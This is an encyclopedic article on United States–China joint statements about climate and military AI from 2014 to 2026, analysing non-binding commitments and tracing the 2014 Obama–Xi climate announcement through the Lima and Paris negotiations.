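# United States–China joint statements on climate and military AI, 2014–2026

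## What a joint statement between rivals is, and how to judge one

The United States and China are the world's two largest economies, largest emitters of greenhouse gases and leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). They are also rivals in trade, technology and military power, above all around Taiwan. Since 2014 their presidents have still made several public promises to each other about dangers to both countries. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced climate targets together in Beijing in November 2014, a year before nearly 200 countries concluded the Paris Agreement on climate change. Officials from both governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi returned to AI at three meetings in 2026.

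Diplomats call promises of this kind political commitments. They are public promises between governments that no court or treaty body can enforce, and either side can drop one without breaking the law. These commitments come in several forms, and the form considerably affects how much an outsider can know about what the two sides agreed.

### Treaties, executive agreements, joint statements and readouts

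In international law, a treaty is any written agreement between states that international law governs. A state that breaks one may owe reparations, and the injured state may take countermeasures. American constitutional law uses the word more narrowly, for an agreement that the president sends to the Senate and that two thirds of the senators present approve. Presidents now seldom seek that approval. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway report in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023) that the Clinton administration submitted about 23 treaties a year and the Obama administration about five. John Kerry, Obama's Secretary of State and a former senator, gave a House committee this explanation in 2015: "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

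An executive agreement also binds the United States under international law, but the president concludes it without the two-thirds Senate vote. Some executive agreements rest on a statute, some on an earlier treaty, and some on the president's own constitutional powers, which most lawyers think cover only a narrow range of subjects. Obama was able to bring the United States into the Paris Agreement without going to the Senate because its emission targets are not legally binding. Bradley and colleagues attribute this to the word "should", since a legal duty would have required "shall".

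A joint statement is a single text that representatives of two or more states issue after a meeting to set out what they agreed, what they intend to do or what they both think. It creates no legal duty, whether it is called an announcement, a communiqué or a declaration. Bradley and colleagues collected more than eight hundred statements and communiqués from the White House and the State Department, some containing only shared values and others containing measurable pledges. The State Department advises officials who draft non-binding texts to write "should" or "intend to" and to avoid "shall" and "agree", though 84 per cent of the joint statements in the collection contain the word "will".

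The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) is a joint statement in this sense. It is one text in eight numbered paragraphs, and it follows the State Department's advice in its most important part, the emissions targets. The United States "intends to achieve" a cut in its emissions, and China "intends to achieve" a peak in its own.

A readout, unlike a joint statement, is one government's own summary of a meeting, which the other side has not approved. Two governments can still coordinate their readouts so that a particular sentence appears in both, as the United States and China did for Biden and Xi's meeting in Lima in November 2024. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the leaders had agreed on human control over nuclear use and that this would appear in the readout, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake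 Sullivan* (2024). It appeared in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and, in almost the same words, in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The White House wrote that the leaders "affirmed" the need for human control, while the ministry wrote that they "stressed" it.

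The two documents match less well elsewhere. The American readout also has a sentence on developing military AI prudently, which the Chinese readout lacks. Chinese officials published that point about three and a half hours later, in a spokesperson's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). An outsider therefore has to compare three documents to learn what Lima settled. Bradley and colleagues do not count such coordinated but non-identical statements as joint statements. Their example is the 2015 cybersecurity agreement between Obama and Xi, which the White House announced in a fact sheet and China in a readout. As of 2023 nobody had published the agreement itself.

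The Geneva talks on AI in May 2024 produced no joint statement. The two governments gave separate accounts, as PBS reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. The White House issued a *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), and China's State Council posted *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Each government used its account to complain about the other.

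Most public information about the 2026 meetings comes from officials who described them afterwards. In May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering major operations. The first promise is much broader than the second, and a joint text would show which one the leaders made.

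### Why rivals make promises that nobody can enforce

The two governments issued joint statements partly because they are convenient. A president can make a non-binding agreement on almost any subject without a vote in Congress, and can leave it just as easily. Joint statements also come out during or at the end of a summit, when there is no time for ratification. This explains why the two governments did not write a treaty, but not why they put anything in writing at all.

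One reason rivals issue joint statements is that other countries are listening. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *Getting past "You go first"*, describes a deadlock before 2014 in which Washington and Beijing blamed each other for climate change and waited for each other to act, repeatedly stalling the global talks. Together the two countries produced over a third of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, so a smaller country could reasonably hold back its own target until it knew what they would do. In the 2014 announcement, the two governments said they hoped to "inject momentum into the global climate negotiations" and encourage other countries to put forward targets, preferably by the first quarter of 2015. Kerry called the announcement an important signal in an article carried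 at the time by Scoop, a New Zealand news site.

A joint statement can also put a government's reputation at stake, though less than a treaty does. In Charles Lipson's standard account, *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), states use treaties to make promises credible by staking their reputation on keeping them, and choose informal agreements partly to avoid such a formal and visible pledge. The 2014 announcement only partly fits this account. It was informal, but the two presidents issued it publicly and included numerical targets: the United States would cut emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from the 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Anyone with the emissions data can check a figure, so a leader who names one takes a risk that a leader who promises to act "in a prudent and responsible manner" (the American wording on military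 AI at Lima) does not. Bradley and colleagues note that governments often expect to lose less reputation by leaving a non-binding agreement, and that a vote in the legislature would have given the other side more evidence of how deep the support runs.

Governments also issue joint statements because their officials need permission to deal with a rival power, and a statement by two presidents supplies it. The 2014 announcement gave new tasks to a joint climate working group set up the year before. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the 2026 dialogue to cover ways of testing AI models and a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents. Such work can continue through routine. Bradley and colleagues cite the lawyer Richard Baxter's 1980 observation that bureaucrats tend, out of habit, to do what they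 have said they would do.

They also interviewed a Justice Department official who called non-binding agreements "trust-building exercises" and said his division tended to use them with China, India and Russia, where relations were less developed. Such agreements suit partners who do not trust each other, because if one side stops sharing information, the other can stop too and has lost little. They work badly when one side must do its part first and the other delivers later, which gives the first side good reason to want a binding agreement.

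### The sceptical view

All of these reasons assume that the text makes some difference, but it may not. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, points out that some agreements require deep changes of policy while others "simply ratify the status quo ante", meaning that they write down what the parties were already doing. A sceptic suspects that most joint statements between rivals are of the second kind. Leaders who want a successful summit, and who know that no legislature will examine the text, have a strong incentive to promise what their ministries have already planned. If the sceptic is right, a government can keep its promise without the promise having changed its behaviour.

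Sceptics have some reason to suspect that the climate statements promised only what the two governments would have done anyway. By November 2014, according to Harvard's Program on Negotiation, Obama had begun to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants, and cheap natural gas was displacing coal in the United States. China was building solar and wind plants, and its leaders had declared a "war" on air pollution, to which the same account attributes 1.2 million premature deaths in China in 2010. The same suspicion is easier to explain for nuclear weapons, because a government that never meant to let software launch a missile gives up nothing by promising that a person will decide.

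But in the same history, both governments had reasons to act and still held back because each feared acting alone. When that is the obstacle, announcing two plans on the same day can change what each side is willing to do, even if both plans already existed. Bradley and colleagues make the related point that a non-binding text may give enough assurance when the parties' interests converge and they only need to settle terms. This argument holds only when each side is willing to act as long as the other does. If one side would gain by secretly breaking its word, a statement alone does not protect the other, and such temptations are more common with military technology than with power stations.

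### Four questions

Whether the sceptic is right about a given text depends on evidence, and four questions bring most of it out:

1. Did a side promise something new?
2. Did conduct change?
3. Did the promise outlast a crisis or a change of government?
4. Did it lead to a further agreement?

Whether a promise was new depends on what each government had already announced, and the answer may differ for the two sides. The word "first" can easily mislead. Sullivan said that Lima was the first time the United States and China had made their statement about nuclear weapons. The joint position was new, but that doesn't show whether either government had to change its policy to agree to it.

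Conduct is the most important of the four and the hardest to judge. The test is whether a government did something it would probably not have done otherwise. American emissions were already falling before 2014, partly because gas was cheap, so a later fall does not by itself show that Obama's pledge had an effect. Outsiders can barely apply the test to nuclear weapons, because states keep secret their nuclear command and control, which is the people, sensors, communications and procedures they use to warn of an attack and to order or release weapons. Nobody outside may know whether a statement changed a government's conduct in this area, and that lack of knowledge does not show that the statement had no effect.

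Survival is a fair test of a joint statement because non-binding promises are easy to abandon. Robert Lansing, Woodrow Wilson's Secretary of State, told senators in 1919 that his agreement with Japan about China stated American policy only for as long as the president and the State Department wished to continue it. Some such agreements last anyway. The United States and China issued the Shanghai Communiqué, which opened the way to diplomatic relations, in 1972, and in Lima in 2024 Xi still counted it among the texts that form the political foundation of the relationship. A change of president can threaten such a promise, and so can linkage, where a government makes cooperation on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another, such as Taiwan. A promise can also lapse without any announcement when officials stop meeting.

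A non-binding statement can lead to a binding agreement. Countries around the Baltic Sea issued declarations in 1988 and 1992 that led to a binding convention on protecting its marine environment. The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) presents a similar sequence, from a meeting between Obama and Xi in 2013 through the 2014 announcement to joint presidential statements in September 2015 and March 2016. Such a sequence proves little unless the later text adds something, such as a firmer duty, more countries or a way of checking compliance, and there is some sign that the negotiators built on the earlier one.

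The answers may conflict. A statement with nothing new in it may still start talks that lead to a stronger agreement, and an ambitious one may be abandoned after the next election.

### The cases by date

- 12 November 2014, Beijing: Obama and Xi issue a joint announcement of climate targets.
- 25 September 2015, Washington: Obama and Xi issue a joint presidential statement on climate before the Paris conference.
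- 12 December 2015, Paris: nearly 200 countries conclude the Paris Agreement, a treaty in international law with non-binding national targets.
- March 2016: Obama and Xi issue another joint presidential statement on climate.
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: officials hold the first AI dialogue and publish separate readouts.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear use, in matching sentences of separate readouts.
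- May 2026, China: Trump and Xi agree to hold a government dialogue on AI.
- September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi agree on a direct channel for warnings of serious AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi agree, by Bessent's account, that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI.

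## The Obama–Xi climate announcement of November 2014

Hu's *Clearing the Air With a Sino-U.S. Climate Pact* reports that Kerry, around the time of Obama and Xi's announcement in Beijing, described the United States and China as having led opposing camps in the UN climate talks for about twenty years. China argued that rich countries had caused most of the warming and should cut their emissions first. American governments replied that no agreement could work, or win votes in Congress, if it required nothing of the largest developing countries.

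### The deadlock from Kyoto to Copenhagen

The dispute grew out of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which divided countries into developed and developing but gave neither group precise obligations. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added emissions targets, deadlines and strict reporting rules for developed countries only. Todd Stern worked on Kyoto in Bill Clinton's White House and later became Obama's climate envoy. In *Todd Stern* (2019), an interview for Georgetown University's U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast, he pointed out that the protocol set no date or level of wealth at which a developing country would take on obligations. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave developing countries roughly the same obligations as rich ones but let them start ten years later.

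The Kyoto Protocol needed the Senate's consent and had no chance of getting it. Months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had passed a resolution, sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel, opposing any climate agreement that would hurt the American economy or leave out developing countries. George W. Bush withdrew from the protocol within months of taking office. By Stern's estimate, it covered only about a quarter of the world's emissions.

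Governments tried again at Copenhagen in December 2009. The United States held that China's duties could differ from American ones in content but not in legal force. Stern argued that a mature economy can cut its emissions outright, while one growing at nine or ten per cent a year can only hold them below the level they would otherwise reach, which may be just as hard. Developing countries refused legally binding targets, and the United States refused to accept them alone. The Danish hosts therefore proposed that everyone make political commitments first and negotiate a binding agreement later. Somebody leaked the Danish draft in the first days of the conference, and delegations that had never seen it protested. The talks came so close to failure that the State Department drafted a speech for Obama to give if they collapsed, according to Mother Jones.

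On the last day, the Americans still wanted China to accept some form of international review of its emissions reports and to submit its pledge to the UN instead of merely announcing it at home. Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, had just backed a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020 for poorer countries. Lee's opinion piece *China Fears Climate Change Openness* describes the offer as a trap for Beijing, because Washington tied the money to outside verification, which China had always refused.

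Obama wanted to settle the matter with Wen Jiabao, the Chinese premier. His staff learned that Wen was at his hotel and that some of the Chinese delegation had gone to the airport, according to a White House briefing published by the American Presidency Project. They later found Wen in a meeting with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa, and Obama walked in uninvited. In under an hour Wen accepted both demands, with the review softened to "international consultations and analysis". Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate negotiator, objected so loudly that Obama asked what he was saying. Wen replied, "Not important," according to Stern's account, which the University of Chicago has summarised.

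The full conference then declined to adopt the accord and only took note of it. Much of the blame fell on China. One widely read article accused it of wrecking the deal, and a Chinese negotiator suggested that Stern was "ignorant" or "extremely irresponsible", according to Legal Planet's *China and the Paris Agreement* (2015). At a later bilateral session, the United States was called a "preening pig", according to Harvard Law School.

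Copenhagen still left negotiators with a method, in which each country wrote and published its own target. At the Warsaw climate conference in 2013, they replaced the word "commitments" with "contributions", which Forest Trends' *How The Warsaw Climate Talks Spawned The New China-US Climate Deal* (2014) treats as the real turning point. Governments also agreed at Warsaw to announce these contributions by the first quarter of 2015, so Washington and Beijing both expected to publish a target soon, with or without a joint announcement.

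Relations between the two negotiators had improved as well. Stern visited Xie's hometown, took him to a Chicago Cubs baseball game and had him to dinner at home. Stern did not overstate the importance of this, and said at Harvard Law School that countries act on their interests. The two governments had also worked together productively in 2013, when they set up their climate working group and agreed to limit HFCs, the potent greenhouse gases used in air conditioners.

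### The negotiation, January to November 2014

In January 2014 Kerry called Stern to his office and asked what they should do next with China. Stern put the question to his team, and a member suggested that the two presidents announce their targets together in November, when Obama would be in Beijing for a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Stern liked the idea but doubted that China would agree, because it belonged to the developing countries' bloc in the UN talks and might lose support there if it appeared jointly with the Americans.

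He telephoned Xie from Seoul in February. *How a deal was sealed*, by the journalist Goodell, gives the fullest account of what followed, drawn largely from Stern and John Podesta, the White House counsellor who ran Obama's climate policy. Kerry raised the idea with Xi in Beijing a few days after the call. Podesta said the Chinese found it interesting but "were not eager to pursue it". Still, on 15 February the two governments published a short statement agreeing to share information about their plans for limiting emissions after 2020 (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2014). The talks never leaked, so this statement was the best clue outsiders had for nine months.

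In March 2014, Obama wrote to Xi about issues including North Korea and the South China Sea, and proposed that both countries make serious climate contributions after 2020. Xi was noncommittal when they met in The Hague later that month, American officials told The Irrawaddy.

The United States had a credibility problem because China expected the richer country to move first and Congress was not going to pass a climate law. Obama therefore had to rely on existing powers. In June 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed the Clean Power Plan, a rule that would cut power plant emissions to 30 per cent below the 2005 level by 2030. Courts could still strike down the rule, but American negotiators could now point to a specific policy.

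Kerry, Podesta and Stern went to Beijing in July for the annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue. The day before it opened, the American and Chinese teams spent a full day on the costs of different levels of emissions cuts. Podesta and Stern also met Zhang Gaoli, the vice premier responsible for climate, and heard that a deal might be possible, but not until 2015. The Americans wanted it sooner, because an earlier announcement would give them more influence over the Paris negotiations. Stern did not yet know what kind of target China might choose, and mentioned a cap on carbon, a cap on coal and a quota for renewable energy as possibilities.

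In early September, Obama sent Xi a second letter, two pages long, about what the November visit could achieve. Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, visited China that month and received a signal that Beijing wanted to proceed. Xi then did not attend the UN climate summit in New York, which some observers took as a bad sign, but he sent Zhang, who asked to see Obama and told him that Xi had decided to make the deal and wanted to announce it around the APEC summit.

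Xie gave a slightly different account of this meeting, in which the proposal came from China. He told Hu, of the Chinese magazine Caixin, that Zhang delivered an invitation to the summit from Xi, along with Xi's call to cooperate more on climate and set goals for the years after 2020. In Dialogue Earth's version of the interview, *Climate targets will drive sustainable development, says China’s chief climate negotiator*, Xie also said both sides understood from the start that each country would choose its own target, which "put both sides at ease".

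When Podesta and Stern returned to Beijing in the last week of October, the Chinese proposed that their country's carbon dioxide emissions would stop growing around 2030. The Americans wanted an earlier date but learned that the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership, had already approved this one. The Americans' own target, a cut of 26 to 28 per cent, combined the reductions they expected under existing law with those from further steps Obama might take before he left office.

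Neither side changed its main target to suit the other, and the bargaining turned to the rest of the text. Podesta and Stern feared that critics would accuse them of letting China pollute freely until 2030. They had heard that China had an internal goal of drawing about 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by that year, and they pressed China to publish it. The Chinese hesitated, and they wanted language on the different obligations of developed and developing countries that the Americans could not accept. Podesta and Stern flew home without a deal.

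A week of emails and calls followed. Negotiators were still working on the terms as the crew prepared Air Force One, and it was unclear until shortly before take-off whether the two countries would announce the deal jointly, according to Politico's *The climate deal that almost wasn’t* (2014). Podesta told Obama they could still walk away.

According to Goodell, the negotiators settled the remaining points the day before the summit. China agreed to publish the 20 per cent goal, to promise to try to peak its emissions before 2030, and to describe the targets as part of a long-term move away from carbon. Podesta said this description mattered a great deal to Obama. In return, the United States accepted a reference to differentiation, the rule that countries' climate duties differ with their responsibility and means. The presidents discussed the agreement over a long dinner and announced it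 the next morning. Xie, however, recalled that the text was finalized only on the day of the announcement.

Several things made China willing to join the announcement. Smog had angered ordinary city dwellers, and the government already wanted to move the economy away from heavy industry and coal. Xie told a Beijing press conference that China had built itself a mechanism for forcing reform (State Council Information Office transcript, 2014). An international target would help the central government push through domestic changes it already favoured. Climate was also an easier subject than most. According to China-US Focus' *The Path to Paris* (2021), tension was rising over the South China Sea, cybersecurity and trade, and leaders on both sides wanted an area where cooperation could steady the relationship.

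Obama gave the climate agreement more prominence in public than Xi did. At their news conference in Beijing, Obama called it a "historic agreement" and a major milestone, while Xi gave it a few sentences between remarks on military confidence-building and counterterrorism (Obama administration, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China in Beijing*, 2014). The next day's newspapers differed in the same way. Inside Energy & Environment, a law firm's blog, reported that the story ran at or near the top of every major American paper it checked but on page 2 of the People's Daily, which led with the Obama–Xi talks as a whole.

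### What the text commits each side to

In the central paragraph, the presidents "announced their respective post-2020 actions". The document therefore combines two national declarations, neither conditional on the other. It has no procedure for checking the targets and no provision for one side abandoning its target.

The American cut of 26 to 28 per cent covers greenhouse gases across the whole economy, and the United States intends "to make best efforts" to reach 28 per cent. China's peak covers only carbon dioxide. China intends "to make best efforts to peak early" and to raise the non-fossil share of its primary energy (all the energy it consumes, counted before power stations and refineries convert it) to around 20 per cent by 2030. The announcement set no level for the peak, so China's emissions could rise by any amount beforehand without breaking the promise.

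"Intends" describes a government's plan, which can change, and "best efforts" is weaker still, since a government can try hard and fail. In the English text "intends" governs both phrases, so the United States only intends to make best efforts on the last two points. The official Chinese version, Xinhua's *中美气候变化联合声明* (2014), is slightly firmer because it uses a verb meaning "plans" for the main targets and then states that each country "will strive" for the more ambitious figure. *China, US promise to reduce emissions* (Lan, 2014) reproduces China Daily's English version, which puts China and Xi before the United States and Obama but otherwise opens in the same words.

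Reporters in Beijing asked Xie most often why China had promised that its emissions would peak "around" 2030 and not before. He answered that officials had studied the matter for eighteen months to two years, and that setting a precise date sixteen years ahead would not be scientific. To show how forecasts go wrong, he cited rich countries, which had made promises for 2020 and then run into a financial crisis. Chinese research institutes had estimated that the peak would come between 2025 and 2035, or as late as 2040 if the government took no special measures, according to *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change* (2015), a digest of Chinese commentary. The government chose 2030, the middle of the 2025–2035 range.

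Obama and Xi committed to a Paris agreement reflecting "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, in light of different national circumstances". China got the established principle and the United States got the final clause about national circumstances, an outcome China-US Focus describes as a compromise. National circumstances can change as a country grows richer, whereas Kyoto's two fixed lists of countries don't allow for such change. The presidents also wanted the Paris agreement to apply to all parties, a formula that UN negotiators had adopted at Durban in 2011. The wording on differentiation reappeared in the Paris Agreement.

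Chinese specialists valued this sentence more than the figures. Researchers at the government's National Centre for Climate Strategy called it a huge gain for China and compared the deal to a boat, which can always speed up once its direction is set. Xie described the two countries' different types of target, an absolute cut in emissions for the United States and a peak for China, as differentiation in practice.

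The rest of the document lists joint projects, which are more concrete than the targets. The two governments would extend a shared clean-energy research centre, bring together leading low-carbon cities, and build a carbon storage project in China. The White House said a related pilot would inject about a million tons of carbon dioxide underground each year and draw out about 1.4 million cubic metres of fresh water.

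### The arithmetic of the pledges

In 2009, Obama had set a goal of emissions about 17 per cent below the 2005 level in 2020. Whether the 2014 pledge was ambitious depends on how much faster emissions would have to fall after 2020. If the 2005 level is 100, the earlier goal was about 83 in 2020, and the new one was 72 to 74 in 2025.

| Period | Emissions (2005 = 100) | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
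| 2005–2020, 17% pledge | 100 to 83 | 1.2% |
| 2020–2025, 26% pledge | 83 to 74 | 2.3% |
| 2020–2025, 28% pledge | 83 to 72 | 2.8% |

These are compound rates, so each year's fall is a percentage of the previous year's emissions, and they match the White House's figures. The administration described the change as doubling the pace. Measured in percentage points of the 2005 level, the increase is somewhat smaller, from about 1.1 points a year to between 1.8 and 2.2. These figures all assume that the United States met its 17 per cent target in 2020; a shortfall would have required faster cuts over the next five years.

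Stern justified the 28 per cent figure to Goodell by saying that it put the United States on a straight line to an 80 per cent cut by 2050, a goal many governments shared. The claim roughly holds if 2005 is the base year throughout. A straight line from 17 per cent in 2020 to 80 per cent in 2050 passes through 27.5 per cent in 2025, so a government that stopped at 26 per cent would have to cut faster later to reach the 2050 goal.

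China's non-fossil target is harder to judge because it is a share of a growing total. The share was 9.8 per cent at the end of 2013, so reaching 20 per cent means roughly doubling it. But if total energy use rose by a third over the same period, the supply of non-fossil energy would have to reach about 2.7 times its 2013 level. Most non-fossil sources produce electricity, so nearly all of that growth would come from new power plants.

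The White House estimated that China would need an additional 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity by 2030. A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The additional capacity would be more than that of all China's coal-fired plants at the time and close to the total generating capacity of the United States. Building it over sixteen years would mean adding 50 to 62 gigawatts a year, or about one a week. The figure is large partly because wind and solar plants run well below full capacity most of the time, so a gigawatt of wind or solar yields less electricity than a gigawatt of coal.

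The 20 per cent target for 2030 looks less striking beside China's earlier promise to other governments to reach about 15 per cent by 2020. Rising from 9.8 to 15 per cent meant adding about 0.7 percentage points a year, while rising from 15 to 20 per cent by 2030 meant adding only 0.5. The Chinese government also had the 20 per cent goal internally before the Americans asked about it. China's new step was to publish it, together with a date for peak emissions that the White House called the first China had ever agreed to.

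### Whether the deal was one-sided

Republicans attacked the deal at once. Mitch McConnell, about to become Senate majority leader, called it an "unrealistic plan", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). The columnist Charles Krauthammer called it the most one-sided bargain since the sale of Manhattan for $24. Critics argued that the United States had agreed to expensive cuts starting immediately, while China had agreed to do nothing for sixteen years.

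Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, replied that this made sense only if Chinese leaders planned to wake up on New Year's Eve in 2029 and build 1,000 gigawatts of clean energy overnight. He was right that construction had to start much earlier. A country cannot double its non-fossil share of energy in a year, and an emissions peak in 2030 requires decisions in the 2010s about which power stations to build. Podesta and Stern had insisted on the 20 per cent goal for this reason.

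China's target of a 20 per cent non-fossil share of energy by 2030 did not cap its emissions, because fossil fuel use could still rise if total energy use grew fast enough. If China's energy use rose by a third by 2030, it could meet the target and still burn about 18 per cent more fossil energy than in 2013. If energy use doubled, it would burn about 77 per cent more. The effect on the climate therefore depended on how fast the Chinese economy grew and how efficiently it used energy, and the two presidents had fixed neither.

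Defenders of the deal also thought it was wrong to expect equal cuts from both countries. China emitted far less per person than the United States, and much of the carbon dioxide already in the air came from two centuries of burning fuel in America and Europe. Stern had accepted since Copenhagen that a fast-growing country would make a different kind of pledge. Compared with their positions at Kyoto, where China had no target, China had moved further than the United States. Jairam Ramesh, an Indian legislator and experienced climate negotiator, told Goodell that China's move set a higher standard for other nations. Activists in poorer countries complained about both pledges, which together fell well short of what scientists thought necessary to limit warming to 2 degrees.

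Duck of Minerva, a blog by international relations scholars, suggested in its first comments on the deal that China's emissions might have peaked around 2030 anyway. Chinese estimates support this only in part. The target date was ten years earlier than the estimated peak if China took no special measures, but several institutes had expected a peak before 2030. Xie described the target as ambitious but attainable with enough effort. The American target is open to the same doubt, since officials had based it mostly on reductions they thought possible under existing law.

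### Obama's promise or the country's

The Democrats had just lost the Senate, and McConnell promised to use his new majority against the power-plant rules. The 2025 target was almost out of reach without them. Obama would leave office in January 2017, and Americans would elect a president three times before the end of 2025. David Victor, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Goodell it was not yet clear whether this was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement".

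Podesta thought China's pledge was more secure. The Standing Committee had approved it, and the National People's Congress would write it into law. Xie explained that emissions targets would go into each five-year plan, which, once approved by the legislature, binds provinces, cities and large companies. As an example of how seriously officials took the targets, he said that some regions had cut off power in 2009 and 2010 to meet them.

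Legal force of this kind lets the central government discipline a province or a steel mill, but the party leaders who made the pledge also control the legislature that would enact it, so they could revise it. China's advantage was continuity of leadership, since no opposition party was waiting to take office and reverse the policy.

Chinese officials saw the same American weakness that Victor did. The researchers at the National Centre for Climate Strategy expected opposition in Congress to make the target hard to meet, even with help from American states and companies. Two weeks after the announcement, a reporter asked Xie whether China could accept the American target if the Republicans rejected it. He declined to comment on another country's domestic politics, but later in the press conference he returned to the subject himself. He said that the United States had failed to ratify Kyoto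 because of its domestic politics, and that China worried the 2015 agreement would meet the same problem.

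## How the announcement fed into the Paris Agreement

The last annual UN climate conference before Paris opened in Lima, Peru, on 1 December 2014, days after Xie's press conference. Delegates from more than 190 countries had to decide what information countries should supply with their self-chosen pledges, and to prepare an outline of the Paris text. The mood was good at first. *Summary report, 1–14 December 2014* (2014), from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, lists several reasons, including the American and Chinese targets, the European Union's target for 2030, and the roughly $10 billion that governments had pledged to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries. By the second week, the talks had stalled over the old question of what each country was obliged to do.

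### Six words in Lima

The G77, a bloc of 133 developing countries, wanted the countries classed as rich in the 1992 convention to commit to cuts before its members did, according to Ed King, who covered the talks for the news site RTCC. The United States and the EU refused because emissions in the large developing economies had grown so much since 1992.

In Lima, China sided with the G77 and also belonged to a smaller, firmer group, the Like-Minded Developing Countries. As Meyer (2014) explained in *Confronting the Elephant in the Room*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, this group wanted rich countries to accept economy-wide cuts and developing countries to act only if rich ones supported them with money and technology. China was thus defending a condition for developing countries that it had not attached to its own target the month before. Meyer concluded that the Beijing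 announcement had no effect on China's position in the talks, and Chinese officials suggested in Lima that the American target could be higher.

On Friday 12 December, the day the conference should have ended, the chairs of the negotiations circulated a draft that many developing countries rejected. The Like-Minded group thought it undermined differentiation. Stern met Xie the next afternoon, and they proposed a sentence from their presidents' announcement. Manuel Pulgar-Vidal, the Peruvian environment minister who presided over the conference, put it into the final text. Governments adopted the decision by consensus early on Sunday, 33 hours late according to Darby's interview *Susan Biniaz talks to RTCC about six words*. At a 3 a.m. press conference, Stern told reporters, "Mr Xie and I were able to offer that language up in effect". He said the words had been a way through the difficulty.

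The third paragraph of the Lima decision, in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twentieth session* (2014), copies almost word for word the sentence on differentiation from the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change*, including its closing phrase, "in light of different national circumstances". "UNFCCC" refers both to the 1992 convention and to the UN office that runs it.

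Susan Biniaz, the State Department's lead climate lawyer, had written those six words. She told Darby that there was no "one magic phrase" and that she had taken many options into the talks with China. She had done similar work at the 2011 Durban conference where, according to Stern, she persuaded India by changing "legal outcome" to "agreed outcome with legal force".

Both sides made concessions in Lima. The Durban decision that launched the Paris negotiations did not mention differentiation, because governments could not agree on what it meant. The next two conferences referred only to the convention's "principles", as Rajamani (2015) notes in *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement*. The Lima sentence named the principle again, as developing countries had demanded, and in exchange they accepted the phrase about national circumstances.

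Governments then interpreted the sentence in opposite ways. Raman and Bose's *'Common but differentiated responsibilities' principle restored* reports that Malaysia, speaking for the Like-Minded group, told the closing session that the sentence restored differentiation to its rightful place. India's environment minister told reporters he had what he wanted. Christiana Figueres, the UN's climate chief, thought the sentence added a third consideration, national circumstances, to historical responsibility and capability. Michael Jacobs, a British climate policy specialist, wrote for Project Syndicate that "The firewall has been breached", meaning the barrier between rich and poor countries' obligations.

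Rajamani sets out the legal basis for both views. On one reading, the six words make a country's responsibilities grow as it becomes richer. On the other, they may add very little, because the principle already mentioned "respective capabilities", which depend on national circumstances anyway. Meyer thought the words had only hidden the dispute without resolving it, and that this would not work again in Paris, where much more was at stake. He was right that Lima did not settle who must do what. But the Lima decision left out the old lists, so a government that wanted them back in 2015 had to argue from a text without them.

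### From Lima to Article 2

When Xi visited Washington in September 2015, he and Obama tried to narrow the remaining disagreements before Paris. Their *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015) repeats the Lima sentence and adds that differentiation should appear "in relevant elements of the agreement in an appropriate manner". Dialogue Earth's *The Lima accord* reports that, after Lima, Xie had hoped differentiation would apply to "all elements". The narrower word "relevant" suited the Americans, while China gained a promise that differentiation would shape particular provisions as well as the opening principles.

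The statement then addressed two of these elements, reporting and finance. Washington and Beijing had fought at Copenhagen over outside review of China's emissions reports. They now supported a stronger system of reporting and review, with flexibility for "those developing countries that need it in light of their capacities". A developing country able to meet the reporting rules would therefore have less claim to leniency. The two governments also urged developed countries to continue their financial support and encouraged "other countries willing to do so" to help. The United States reaffirmed its pledge of $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund. China promised ¥20 billion, roughly the same amount, through a new fund of its own, which made it a donor without the obligations of a developed country.

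The Paris Agreement of December 2015 has provisions much like these. It has one reporting system for all countries, with flexibility for developing countries that need it. Developed countries must provide finance, and others may do so voluntarily. Every country must prepare a national pledge (formally a nationally determined contribution, or NDC), submit a new one every five years and pursue policies aimed at meeting it, but no country is legally required to achieve its pledge.

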